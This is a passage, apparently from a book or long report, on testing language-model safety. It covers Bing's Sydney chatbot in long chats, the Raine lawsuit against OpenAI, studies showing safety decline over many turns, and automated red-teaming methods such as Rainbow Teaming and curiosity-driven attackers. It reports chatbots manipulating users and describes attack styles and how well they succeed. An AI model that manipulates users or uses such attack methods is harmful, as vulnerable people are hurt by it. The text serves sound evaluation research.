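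## Long conversations with Bing in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

Single-question tests leave out long conversations, whatever languages or subjects they cover. Goh and colleagues left conversations of several turns, each a user message and its reply, for future work. Microsoft encountered this gap in February 2023, when it let a limited group of people try a chatbot in its Bing search engine.

### Two hours with Bing

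In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose (2023) described talking to the chatbot for two hours. He began with ordinary questions, then asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people repress. The chatbot responded with fantasies about hacking computers and spreading propaganda. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and it kept returning to the subject for much of the second hour. When Roose said he was happily married, it replied, "Actually, you're not happily married."

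That was an unhedged claim about something the chatbot could not know. Roose had the conversation only once, so his account doesn't show whether the chatbot would make the claim again. Near the end he asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot gave sensible advice with links, then went back to declaring its love. A tester who had sent only the rake question would have recorded a pass.

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that a long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft added that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chatbot for social entertainment.

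Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that most users' chats were shorter and more focused, and that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". This is doubtful, since anyone in a lab can talk to a chatbot for two hours. Microsoft probably had no reason to try, because it had built a search tool and expected people to search with it.

Microsoft was testing conversations as well as single prompts by April 2023 at the latest, when it described its methods in *The new Bing* (2023). Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results. Microsoft refined GPT-4's instructions until its labels largely agreed with people's. But the templates started from known types of harmful content, and a declaration of love is not an obvious one, so even a two-hour simulated conversation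 that included one might have passed.

Microsoft soon capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. It said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If that count includes the chatbot's replies, 50 messages make 25 turns, well past the point where the trouble began. A random sample of 5,000 preview conversations would have included about 50 that long, so long conversations were far easier to find in traffic than a type of input that makes up 1 in 10,000 messages.

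The cap kept users out of long conversations without changing how the model behaved in them. It also cut off people who were having long, harmless chats, and Microsoft's *Building the New Bing* reported that the company was already raising the limits. In the same post, the head of search wrote that the company had learned more from two weeks of real users than from several months in the lab.

### Complaints from an earlier trial

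Microsoft was testing a chatbot on real users before February 2023. It confirmed that Sydney was its codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that it began testing in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude and had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resembled those that Roose and others received (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). Microsoft later took the forum down, but an archived copy of the thread survives (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*).

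Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. A customer service representative replied by asking whether this was a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, at first claimed that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023), Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

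Users had found this kind of failure months before the launch, but there is no sign that their complaints reached anyone who could act on them. More testing would not have fixed that. It is less clear that conversation length caused the failures in India. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* linked the complaints to long conversations, but the user in the November thread wrote that the chatbot turned rude after being compared with a robot named Sofia. Provocation may have mattered as much as length, which would fit Microsoft's point about tone.

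### Why each turn adds new inputs

A language model does not retain a chat between replies, so the software around it sends the conversation back with every new message. Microsoft said Bing's model received the user's latest message, the recent conversation history, a set of standing instructions and the top search results. When a user sends a tenth message, the model's input can include all ten messages and the nine earlier replies.

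The number of possible inputs grows very quickly over a conversation, because each input includes the earlier messages. If users choose each message from a list of only 1,000, there are 1,000 possible inputs on the first turn, a million on the second and 10^30 on the tenth, even if the model always replies to the same history in the same way. A tester could try all 1,000 opening messages and still have seen none of the inputs possible on turn ten. Most of those histories are probably harmless, since a chat about garden tools, for example, is unlikely to make a model less safe. But testers can't tell in advance which histories will make it less safe.

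The model's own replies also become part of its input. Once the chatbot had written that it loved Roose, its later inputs included that declaration, and it could continue from there. Refusals can weaken in a similar way. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that earlier warnings or partial refusals stay in the conversation history and may encourage a model to keep making concessions instead of refusing again.

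Length also makes it harder to check for confidence. A tester has to resend the whole history to learn whether a failure recurs, because rerunning only the last message in a fresh chat tests a different input and usually produces a safer answer. Regenerating a single reply in a recorded conversation, as OpenAI has since done to forecast failures, keeps the history but doesn't show how the conversation would have continued. Grading also takes more work, because 5,000 conversations of 100 turns each contain 500,000 replies.

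### ChatGPT and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI acknowledged a similar weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025. It wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. OpenAI also described a fault unrelated to length, in which its filters rated messages as less serious than they were and failed to block them.

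On the same day, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that spring, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents alleged that ChatGPT had isolated their son from the people close to him. According to figures from the case reported by Fortune (2025), he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, while OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages as self-harm content. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the family alleged that those systems tracked his decline but never stopped it. If the counts are right, the systems detected many of the dangerous messages, and the failure was in what happened next.

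OpenAI denied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had caused the teen's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's account. But the two sides' counts don't contradict each other, because a conversation can contain both 100 referrals to a hotline and harmful replies. A test that looked only for referrals would pass such a conversation.

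The family also criticised how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o, the model their son used. Tech Policy Press quotes their claim that OpenAI designed it for long conversations but, judging by the GPT-5 system card (OpenAI's published test results for that model), evaluated its safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". According to PPC Land, the family cited figures from the card showing that GPT-4o succeeded on 100% of single-prompt tests about self-harm and 73.5% of tests with several turns.

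A drop that large supports the argument that short tests miss failures, but it may overstate the effect of length because the two tests probably differed in difficulty too. The card came out in August 2025, more than a year after GPT-4o, so it is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI tested before releasing that model.

Thubron counted seven new suits in California in November 2025. In June 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) dealt with a petition to coordinate a group of such cases. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the other two allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months and that they developed psychosis as a result.

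### OpenAI's figures from October 2025

OpenAI published its first estimates of how often these conversations occur on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The table shows the estimates beside the results of automated tests, which measure the share of responses that meet OpenAI's standards. For each subject, OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an update released on 3 October, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

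| Subject | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | August score | October score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

A share of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. The suicide figure covers users whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Some people appear in more than one row, so the shares can't be added.

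The user and message shares depend on OpenAI's own detection system, and the company warned that they may change significantly. Outside experts reviewed the definitions but did not label the traffic. OpenAI accepts some false alarms so that the system catches enough real cases, and because these conversations are so rare, the false alarms could outnumber the real cases, as in the hate speech example. The figures don't show how many people came to harm, or whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

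Other language models graded the tests, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had no test sets for psychosis or emotional reliance when it launched the August model, and ran the model through new ones afterwards. The August scores in these two areas therefore reveal failures that OpenAI's standard tests had not scored. OpenAI already tested for self-harm, but acknowledged a gap there in long conversations.

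OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. This choice also makes the updated model look better, because if two models fail equally often but on different inputs, a test made from one model's failures will favour the other. OpenAI also used the same detailed guides to train the model and track its performance, so the scores don't show how the model handles situations that the guides leave out.

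As a partial check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to hard cases. The updated GPT-5 still gave undesirable responses, but 39% to 52% fewer than GPT-4o. The experts agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so the right verdict was often in dispute. OpenAI also estimated that substandard responses in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80% since August, but without the starting rate nobody can calculate how many remained.

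OpenAI assembled another test set for long conversations from realistic scenarios that it expected models to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. The post doesn't define reliability. If it means the share of safe replies, and each reply fails independently 5% of the time, a conversation with 20 difficult replies would contain at least one failure about 64% of the time. Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would lower that figure. If reliability means the share of whole conversations without a failure, 95% is a much better result. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*).

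### Experiments that count turns

Neither the lawsuits nor OpenAI's published scores isolate the effect of conversation length, but several research teams have measured how a model's behaviour changes from turn to turn.

Safety can decline as early as the second message. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine fell below 4.0 by the third turn, which suggests that specialist training may have weakened their safeguards. But in an attack that builds up over several turns, later messages may contain more harmful requests, which could also lower the score. Researchers could check this by sending the last message alone in a fresh chat. If the model refuses it there but complies after the earlier turns, the earlier turns affected its response.

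*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) describes tests of three leading models with 50 simulated psychiatric patients, in conversations of up to 20 rounds. The models crossed a safety boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the pressure followed a fixed progression, and after 4.64 when the researchers used adaptive probing. A five-turn cap like Bing's would have stopped the average fixed-progression conversation in time, but not the average adaptive one. The paper argues that the danger comes less from prohibited words, which filters catch easily, than from a model overstepping bit by bit as it tries to comfort someone. A long test scored by a word filter would miss that behaviour even if it included the right inputs.

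*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* compared conversations of 11 and 101 turns. Under persistent pressure from the user, safety declined with length and fell as low as 15% at the greatest depth. The decline recurred with different random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Safety on the first turn did not reliably predict safety later on. Most existing multi-turn tests use only three to ten turns, so they would end before the 15 questions at which Microsoft saw trouble. However, the 15% figure is a worst case under deliberate pressure, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet such failures. Similarly, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients predicted real people's results poorly.

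Users can also make a model less reliable without meaning to. In health conversations, *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when a user kept raising other possible concerns, as a worried patient might easily do, the model became less likely to keep its initial answer. It also became worse at recognising the correct explanation when the user suggested it. A single-turn test may show that a model answers the opening message confidently and correctly every time, but the same patient may still leave the conversation with the wrong answer.

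## How Rainbow Teaming searches a grid of prompt types

Microsoft and OpenAI learned how their chatbots failed in long conversations largely from their users. To find such failures before release, a developer can have one language model write prompts, send them to the model under test, and keep the ones that produce harmful answers. But a program that aims only for harmful answers tends to find one trick that works and keep writing variations on it, so the developer learns mostly about one weakness. Players of *Beat the Machine* similarly kept probing a weakness once they had found it.

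Rainbow Teaming instead sorts prompts into a grid of types and keeps the most effective prompt it has found for each type. Researchers call this approach quality-diversity search and used it to design robots years before anyone tried it on language models.

### MAP-Elites

Rainbow Teaming uses a version of MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. A quality-diversity search for fast robots returns the fastest robot for each combination of traits the designer cares about, such as tall and heavy or tall and light, whereas an ordinary search returns one fast robot.

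The user first chooses a way to score solutions, such as a robot's speed, and a few features that describe them, such as height and weight. These features are the descriptors. Dividing each one into intervals produces a grid. The archive stores the best solution found so far for each cell of the grid, known as that cell's elite. The program then works as follows:

1. Generate some solutions at random, measure the score and features of each, and put it in the cell that matches its features. If several belong in one cell, keep the best.
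2. Pick a filled cell at random.
3. Make a slightly changed copy, or mutation, of the solution in that cell.
4. Measure the copy's score and features, which determine the cell it belongs in.
5. Put the copy in that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out or enough of the grid is full.

The copy can land in a different cell from its parent, so a good solution of one kind can lead to a good solution of another. In a test on small neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of several elites and found that these ancestors were often spread across many parts of the grid. A separate search for each cell would have discarded most of them.

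MAP-Elites grew out of Novelty Search, which ignored performance and rewarded solutions only for differing from earlier ones. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley, who had worked on Novelty Search, brought performance back but had each solution compete only with others like it. They argued that ranking every design on one scale was like having butterflies and bacteria compete with bears and badgers on speed. Their algorithm had to compare each solution with its nearest neighbours, while MAP-Elites only has to look up one cell. In Mouret and Clune's neural network test, MAP-Elites beat Lehman and Stanley's algorithm, as well as a conventional evolutionary search and random sampling, on all four measures, though Mouret and Clune described the results as preliminary.

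Researchers have also used MAP-Elites to design walking soft robots, find images that fool image classifiers, and help robots adapt to damage, according to *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017). The main drawback of MAP-Elites is the number of solutions it has to evaluate, as Vassiliades and Mouret noted in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). For a language model, each evaluation requires a query to the model and at least one more to a grader.

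### How Rainbow Teaming adapts it

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts instead of robots. One side of its main grid has ten risk categories, such as self-harm, criminal planning, and violence and hate. The other has ten attack styles, such as role play, misspellings and false claims of authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

The search uses three language models: the target under test, a mutator that rewrites prompts, and a judge. In each round, the program picks a prompt from the archive and a different cell as the destination. Suppose it picks a role-play prompt about criminal planning, and the destination is fraud with misspellings. The mutator rewrites the prompt to be about fraud, then rewrites it again with misspellings. The target answers the new prompt, and the judge compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already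 in the destination cell. The program stores whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer in that cell.

Rainbow Teaming chooses a cell before rewriting a prompt, whereas MAP-Elites makes a copy and then determines its cell. Choosing the cell first lets the program run more rounds on cells whose current prompt is weak. It also means the program treats each rewritten prompt as having the requested attack style.

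The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because once a prompt reaches the top of a fixed scale, a more effective prompt can't score higher. Samvelyan and colleagues also cite evidence that language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on single grades. The judge makes each comparison several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the program uses the majority verdict.

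After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified the answers to about 92% of the prompts in the archive as unsafe for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four are small open models, but the rate was also at least 90% for larger versions of Llama 2. Like the hit rate in *Beat the Machine*, this attack success rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails its users, because it covers only prompts that survived the selection process.

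The rate also depends on the grader. In another test, the program wrote 1,000 prompts aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, counted 66 successes, while a classifier made for that set of behaviours counted eight. With the same mutator, PAIR, an earlier method that repeatedly refines an attack on a single goal, had 14 successes by Llama Guard's count and one by the other classifier's. The evidence that Rainbow Teaming had more successes than PAIR is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate.

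A full grid can also contain the same weakness many times, because one effective prompt may fit several cells with small changes. To limit this, the program discards any rewritten prompt that is too similar to its parent. When Samvelyan and colleagues turned this filter off, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts shared much more wording, with a similarity score that rose from 0.42 to 0.79 (1 means identical).

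### Retraining and searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B and got 1,500 prompts. A larger model wrote refusals for the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs, and they trained the 7B model on those examples. They kept the 300 prompts from the other three runs for testing.

On those 300 prompts, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The model's scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. But when the researchers ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive succeeded.

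The 300 test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same grid, mutator and original target as the training prompts. They probably missed the same kinds of prompts, much as the held-out photographs in the cat-and-dog example contained no white dogs. The second search used the same 100 cells and still found working prompts in about 39 of them. A single cell, such as "fraud with role play", covers a huge number of possible prompts, so a model can learn to refuse the ones it has seen while still answering others.

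It also shows why searching is better than reusing a fixed test, since someone who saw only the 0.3% figure would have thought the problem nearly solved. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds of searching and retraining to make the model more robust, but the 39% figure comes from a single round.

### Reading an archive's scores

Researchers summarise an archive with a few numbers, which are easy to misread. The made-up archive below covers three topics and three ways of asking. Each number is the harm score of the best prompt found for that cell, from 0 for a safe answer to 1 for a very harmful one.

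| | Plain request | Role play | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.2 | 0.9 | empty |
| Hacking | empty | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Medicines | 0.6 | empty | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a prompt, here 5 of 9, or 56%. If answers that score above 0.5 count as harmful, three cells contain a failure. The quality-diversity score is the sum of the scores, here 2.8.

Suppose the search tries a slang prompt about medicines and the answer scores 0.1. The cell was empty, so the prompt goes in. Coverage rises to 6/9 and the quality-diversity score to 2.9, even though the answer is nearly harmless. If the search then finds a plain request about fraud whose answer scores 0.8, that prompt replaces the one whose answer scored 0.2. The number of failing cells rises to four, while coverage stays the same.

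Mouret and Clune note that a cell may stay empty either because no solution with those features exists or because the search failed to find one. They therefore defined coverage as the share of fillable cells that the search fills. Later work on language models usually divides by all the cells, since nobody knows which ones are impossible to fill.

### Three models on a grid of 625 cells

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, February 2026) uses a finer grid to map where models fail. Its two axes describe how someone asks rather than the topic. One runs from a direct request to a highly metaphorical or hypothetical one. The other runs from no claim of authority to a strong claim to be an administrator or expert. Each axis has 25 intervals, which gives 625 cells, and a language model assigns each prompt to one.

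The search started from 100 prompts and sent 15,000 queries to each model. Two other models graded each answer in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the prompt's score. Munshi and colleagues counted a grid cell as a failure if its best prompt scored above 0.5.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 394 (63%) | 227 (36%) | 452 (72%) |
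| Cells above 0.5 | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average score of filled cells | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Quality-diversity score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

Llama-3-8B failed almost everywhere the search covered. GPT-OSS-20B failed in scattered patches, and small changes in how a prompt was framed could switch it between safe and harmful answers. Scattered failures are harder to find with the search method Lakkaraju and colleagues used, because one error is weaker evidence about how the model will respond to similar prompts.

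GPT-5-Mini had no failing cell, but its quality-diversity score was higher than GPT-OSS-20B's because the search filled twice as many cells for GPT-5-Mini and the score adds up all their values, including low ones. Using this total to measure danger would wrongly rank GPT-5-Mini as the more dangerous model.

Every method that Munshi and colleagues tried on GPT-5-Mini, including random prompts, reached a maximum of exactly 0.50. Their settings appear to give half the weight to the graders' safe-or-unsafe votes and half to a probability. If so, 0.50 may be the most an answer can score when neither grader calls it unsafe, and the average of 0.47 need not mean that the answers were moderately harmful.

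With the same budget of 15,000 queries, PAIR reached 395 cells on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 227 for MAP-Elites. At least 168 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty could therefore have been filled. But PAIR found failures in only 73 cells, half as many as MAP-Elites, so MAP-Elites looks better if the aim is to find many kinds of failure.

Some of the comparison figures can't be right. On Llama-3-8B, for example, another method supposedly filled 45 cells, or 7.2% of the grid, but found 173 failing ones. Smaller searches on five more models gave unstable results. Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 failing cells over three runs, with a standard deviation of 77, so a single run could give a very different count.

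The percentage of filled cells that fail can also hide a real change. Munshi and colleagues tried three filters that rewrite or screen prompts before Llama-3-8B sees them, and concluded that such filters can't eliminate regions of failure. With the filter that rewrites prompts according to a set of principles, 91.5% of the filled cells still failed, slightly less than the 93.9% without it. But the search filled only 18.7% of the grid with this filter, so the number of failing cells fell from 370 to about 107. The filter may have made some of the unfilled cells safe, or the search may not have reached them.

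### Later versions of the method

Ruby Teaming (2024) gave the archive a third dimension, a memory of successful attacks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trained the attackers themselves. Its grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. Four copies of a small language model each specialise in certain styles, and a copy earns a reward when its prompt both belongs to the requested cell and draws a harmful answer.

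Against Llama-3.1-8B, this method filled 96% of the grid, compared with 58% for Ruby Teaming and 40% for Rainbow Teaming. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because its attackers learned from prompts that PAIR had already improved, while the two older methods started from the raw prompts.

The 40% also shows how much coverage depends on how prompts are assigned to cells. In the original experiments, Rainbow Teaming filled its whole grid because the program put each rewritten prompt in the cell for the risk and style it had requested. Wang and colleagues used separate models to sort the prompts by risk and style, and many cells stayed empty, though other differences between the experiments may account for part of the gap. When they had a different model relabel the styles of their own prompts, the quality-diversity score fell by 2% to 10%, depending on the target. They note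 that another list of styles would change the cells and the scores.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolved short descriptions of attacks instead of their text. Each description named a strategy, such as a hypothetical framing, and a way of disguising the text. A template then turned the description into a prompt, so a person could see what kind of attack worked. The search filled only 36 of 216 cells. Some of the rest may be impossible to fill, since the third axis was prompt length and every prompt wrapped the same short request in a template. The grader only looked for phrases such as "I cannot", and it was wrong on about 12% of 50 answers checked by hand.

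*T-MAP* (2026) applies the idea to agents, models that can use tools such as email and a file system. It uses an 8 by 8 grid of risks and attack styles, and scores what the agent does instead of what it writes. A prompt counts as fully successful only if the agent completes the harmful task. The program also records which sequences of tool calls worked and uses them to write better prompts. Across five sets of tools, an average of 57.8% of the prompts in the final archive succeeded, compared with 32.5% for a version that followed Rainbow Teaming's approach, without feedback from the tools.

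The agent in that experiment ran on GPT-5-Mini, the model for which Munshi and colleagues found no failing cell. The two studies used different requests, graders and definitions of harm, so the results don't contradict each other. They do show that a map with no failing cells gives little information about conditions outside its grid. For example, a grid that tests only single written answers can't show whether an agent will delete someone's files.

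### What coverage can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out when a developer who finds and fixes failures in most cells of a grid can validly conclude that little danger remains. They studied models that grade the steps of a mathematical solution and searched for edits that make a correct solution wrong while raising its grade. Their argument about coverage applies to any grid.

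Coverage can mean three things. Visitation coverage is the share of cells where the search tried at least one input. Exploit coverage is the share where it found a failure. Robustness coverage is the share where, after repairs, the developer has a valid upper limit on how bad any input in the cell can be. For GPT-5-Mini in the February study, visitation coverage was 72% and exploit coverage was zero. Its robustness coverage is unknown, because even thousands of harmless answers can't rule out a prompt in a cell that would produce a harmful one.

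Even robustness coverage limits only some risks. If a developer perfectly repairs eight cells of a nine-cell grid but the ninth contains the worst failure, the worst case hasn't improved. Shihab and Afrin tested this on a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew, with the worst set to 1. After the search had reached 55% of the cells and a simulated repair had fixed them, the worst remaining severity was 0.954. It was still 0.954 at 82% and 0.616 at 96%.

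High coverage limits the average severity. If a developer has shown that severity is at most 0.02 in 90% of the cells, and it can't exceed 1 in the others, the average is at most 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.118. But this average counts every cell equally, and users don't spread their messages evenly over a grid. If a quarter of the traffic falls in one unrepaired cell, the average is a poor guide to how many people the system will harm.

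To put an upper limit on the worst case, a developer has to show that every possible attack lies within some distance r of one it has tested and repaired, and that severity never changes by more than L per unit of distance. If the tested attacks have a severity of at most ε, the worst case is at most ε + L × r. Shihab and Afrin put rough figures from a real grader into this formula and got 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48. That is well above 0.294, the highest severity they had found, so the limit is of little use. It didn't improve until they had counted all 25 cells of their grid as tested.

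The condition is even harder to meet for chatbots, because a tiny change in wording can greatly change the answer. In the study by Gourabathina and colleagues, extra spaces in patients' messages were enough to change the medical advice.

Shihab and Afrin also tested whether MAP-Elites is the best way to fill a grid. With the same number of attempts, making random changes and trying every cell in turn each found failures in 48% of their 25 cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. A search for the single worst failure found failures in only 12%. Trying every cell takes few attempts in such a small grid, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the benefit comes from having a grid at all.

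### Does a grid find unknown unknowns?

The people who run the search choose the axes, and the program can't add others. Rainbow Teaming's main grid has no axis for the user's language, profession or conversation length, so a program could fill all 100 cells without writing one question in Iraqi Arabic. The grid also contains only single prompts, and Bing's declarations of love came many turns into conversations.

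An axis of the grid may seem to cover a region of inputs without doing so. The grid that Wang and colleagues used includes "uncommon dialects" as an attack style, but this means unusual language meant to confuse the model, and all dialects share that one column. The score also rewards only harmful answers, so even if the search had produced the harmless Iraqi questions that Claude Fable 5 refused, the refusals would have counted as safe.

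Munshi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced their ten-category score with an ordinary toxicity classifier. The search on Llama-3-8B filled almost as many cells as before but counted 288 failures instead of 370. The classifier was poor at recognising harmful text written in a neutral tone, such as misinformation or privacy violations.

Adding axes helps only with gaps that someone has thought of, and it quickly increases the number of rounds needed. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 rounds come to about 20 per cell. Adding axes for ten languages and three conversation lengths would expand the grid to 3,000 cells, which would take 60,000 rounds at the same rate. Bansal and Weld's coverage score for classifiers needed no predefined cells, but it depended on which inputs were in the pool.

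The failures a grid finds may not be confident. In the test on 100 harmful behaviours, a prompt counted as successful if any of four answers was harmful. Rerunning each archived prompt several times would show which failures recur.

Samvelyan and colleagues' trivia experiment comes closer to the original idea of an unknown unknown, because a wrong answer to a plain question gives the user no warning. They used a grid of topic, question word and question length to find ordinary questions that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong, and filled 97% of it. Writing each question from scratch filled 90% and left gaps especially among short questions. The researchers judged correctness by comparing answers with those of a larger model, which also makes mistakes.

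Defenders of the method can reply that a failure may be unknown even when its risk and attack style are both familiar. A team that knows ten risks and ten attack styles may have tried only a few dozen of the 100 combinations, while the search tries them all. Mitra's results support this. Disguising the text without any other framing drew only ambiguous answers from most models, but GPT-4o mini complied with some prompts that combined a disguise with a hypothetical framing. Rainbow Teaming's search also did worse when it could only improve each cell's own prompt, so attacks that worked in one cell helped to find attacks in others.

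This reply holds for gaps between known categories, such as harmful requests put into the past tense. A grid with a column for historical scenarios, like the one Wang and colleagues used, might have led the mutator to such a request even if nobody had thought about verb tenses. After the trouble with Bing, a developer could also have added conversation length as an axis and checked every risk category at every length. But searching the original grid would not have suggested that axis. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid predefined axes by grouping prompts during the search according to the compatibility of their text.

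## Searching for new failures without a fixed grid

Rewarding a program for trying something unlike its earlier attempts lets it search without fixed axes, but this requires a way to measure similarity. Researchers have compared the wording of prompts, their meaning, the model's replies and the activity inside the model, and two attempts can be similar by one measure but different by another.

### Rewarding curiosity

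Some developers use reinforcement learning to train an attacker, a model that writes test prompts. This training makes a model's outputs more likely when they earn a high reward, and here the reward is a classifier's score for how toxic the target model's answer is. With no other reward, the attacker tends to repeat one attack that worked. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker with only this reward against Dolly-v2-7B, a small open model. Seven of the nine sample prompts they published asked the same racist question.

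Their remedy was to reward the attacker for novelty as well. Suppose the attacker reads some starting text z, such as a few ordinary instructions, and writes the prompt x, and the target replies with y. Training maximises the average value of:

R(y) − β·KL − λ₀ log π(x|z) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

- R(y) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic.
- KL measures how far the attacker's choice of words has moved from that of the original, untrained attacker. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language. Its weight β is 0.001.
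- π(x|z) is the probability that the attacker writes x after reading z. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it rewards the attacker for being less predictable. Its weight λ₀ is 0.01.
- B₁(x) is minus the overlap in short word sequences between x and all the earlier prompts.
- B₂(x) is minus the similarity in meaning between x and the earlier prompts. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1.

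The reward terms compete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker repeats a prompt that scores 0.95 for toxicity and 0.9 each for overlap and similarity. Without the KL and predictability terms, its reward is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.85. A new prompt that scores 0.7 for toxicity, 0.1 for overlap and 0.2 for similarity earns 0.4. But an equally new prompt that draws a harmless reply earns −0.3, which is also more than the repeated success earns. Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty weights need tuning so that they don't dominate the training.

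The attacker in these experiments was GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards. When the target had to continue film reviews, the curious attacker drew about as many toxic replies as the ordinary one, with much more varied prompts. Against two instruction-following models, it also drew more toxic replies, probably because it explored more widely.

Hong and colleagues then tested their attacker on Llama 2-chat 7B, whose developers had reported no toxic replies on a standard test. The attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier called toxic. Sixteen people, all authors or their colleagues, tried for five minutes each and found no such prompts in 100 attempts. This is weak evidence about people's ability. If the attacker wrote 40,000 prompts, as in the other instruction-following experiments, it succeeded about once in 200 tries, and at that rate 100 tries would produce nothing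 61% of the time.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewarding an attacker for prompts that differ in meaning from its earlier ones encourages variety at first but works less well as training continues. One possible reason is that the reward depends on a prompt's average similarity to a history that keeps growing. After 30,000 varied prompts, 50 copies of a new one barely change that average, so the attacker loses little reward by writing a 51st.

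### Choosing goals before attacks

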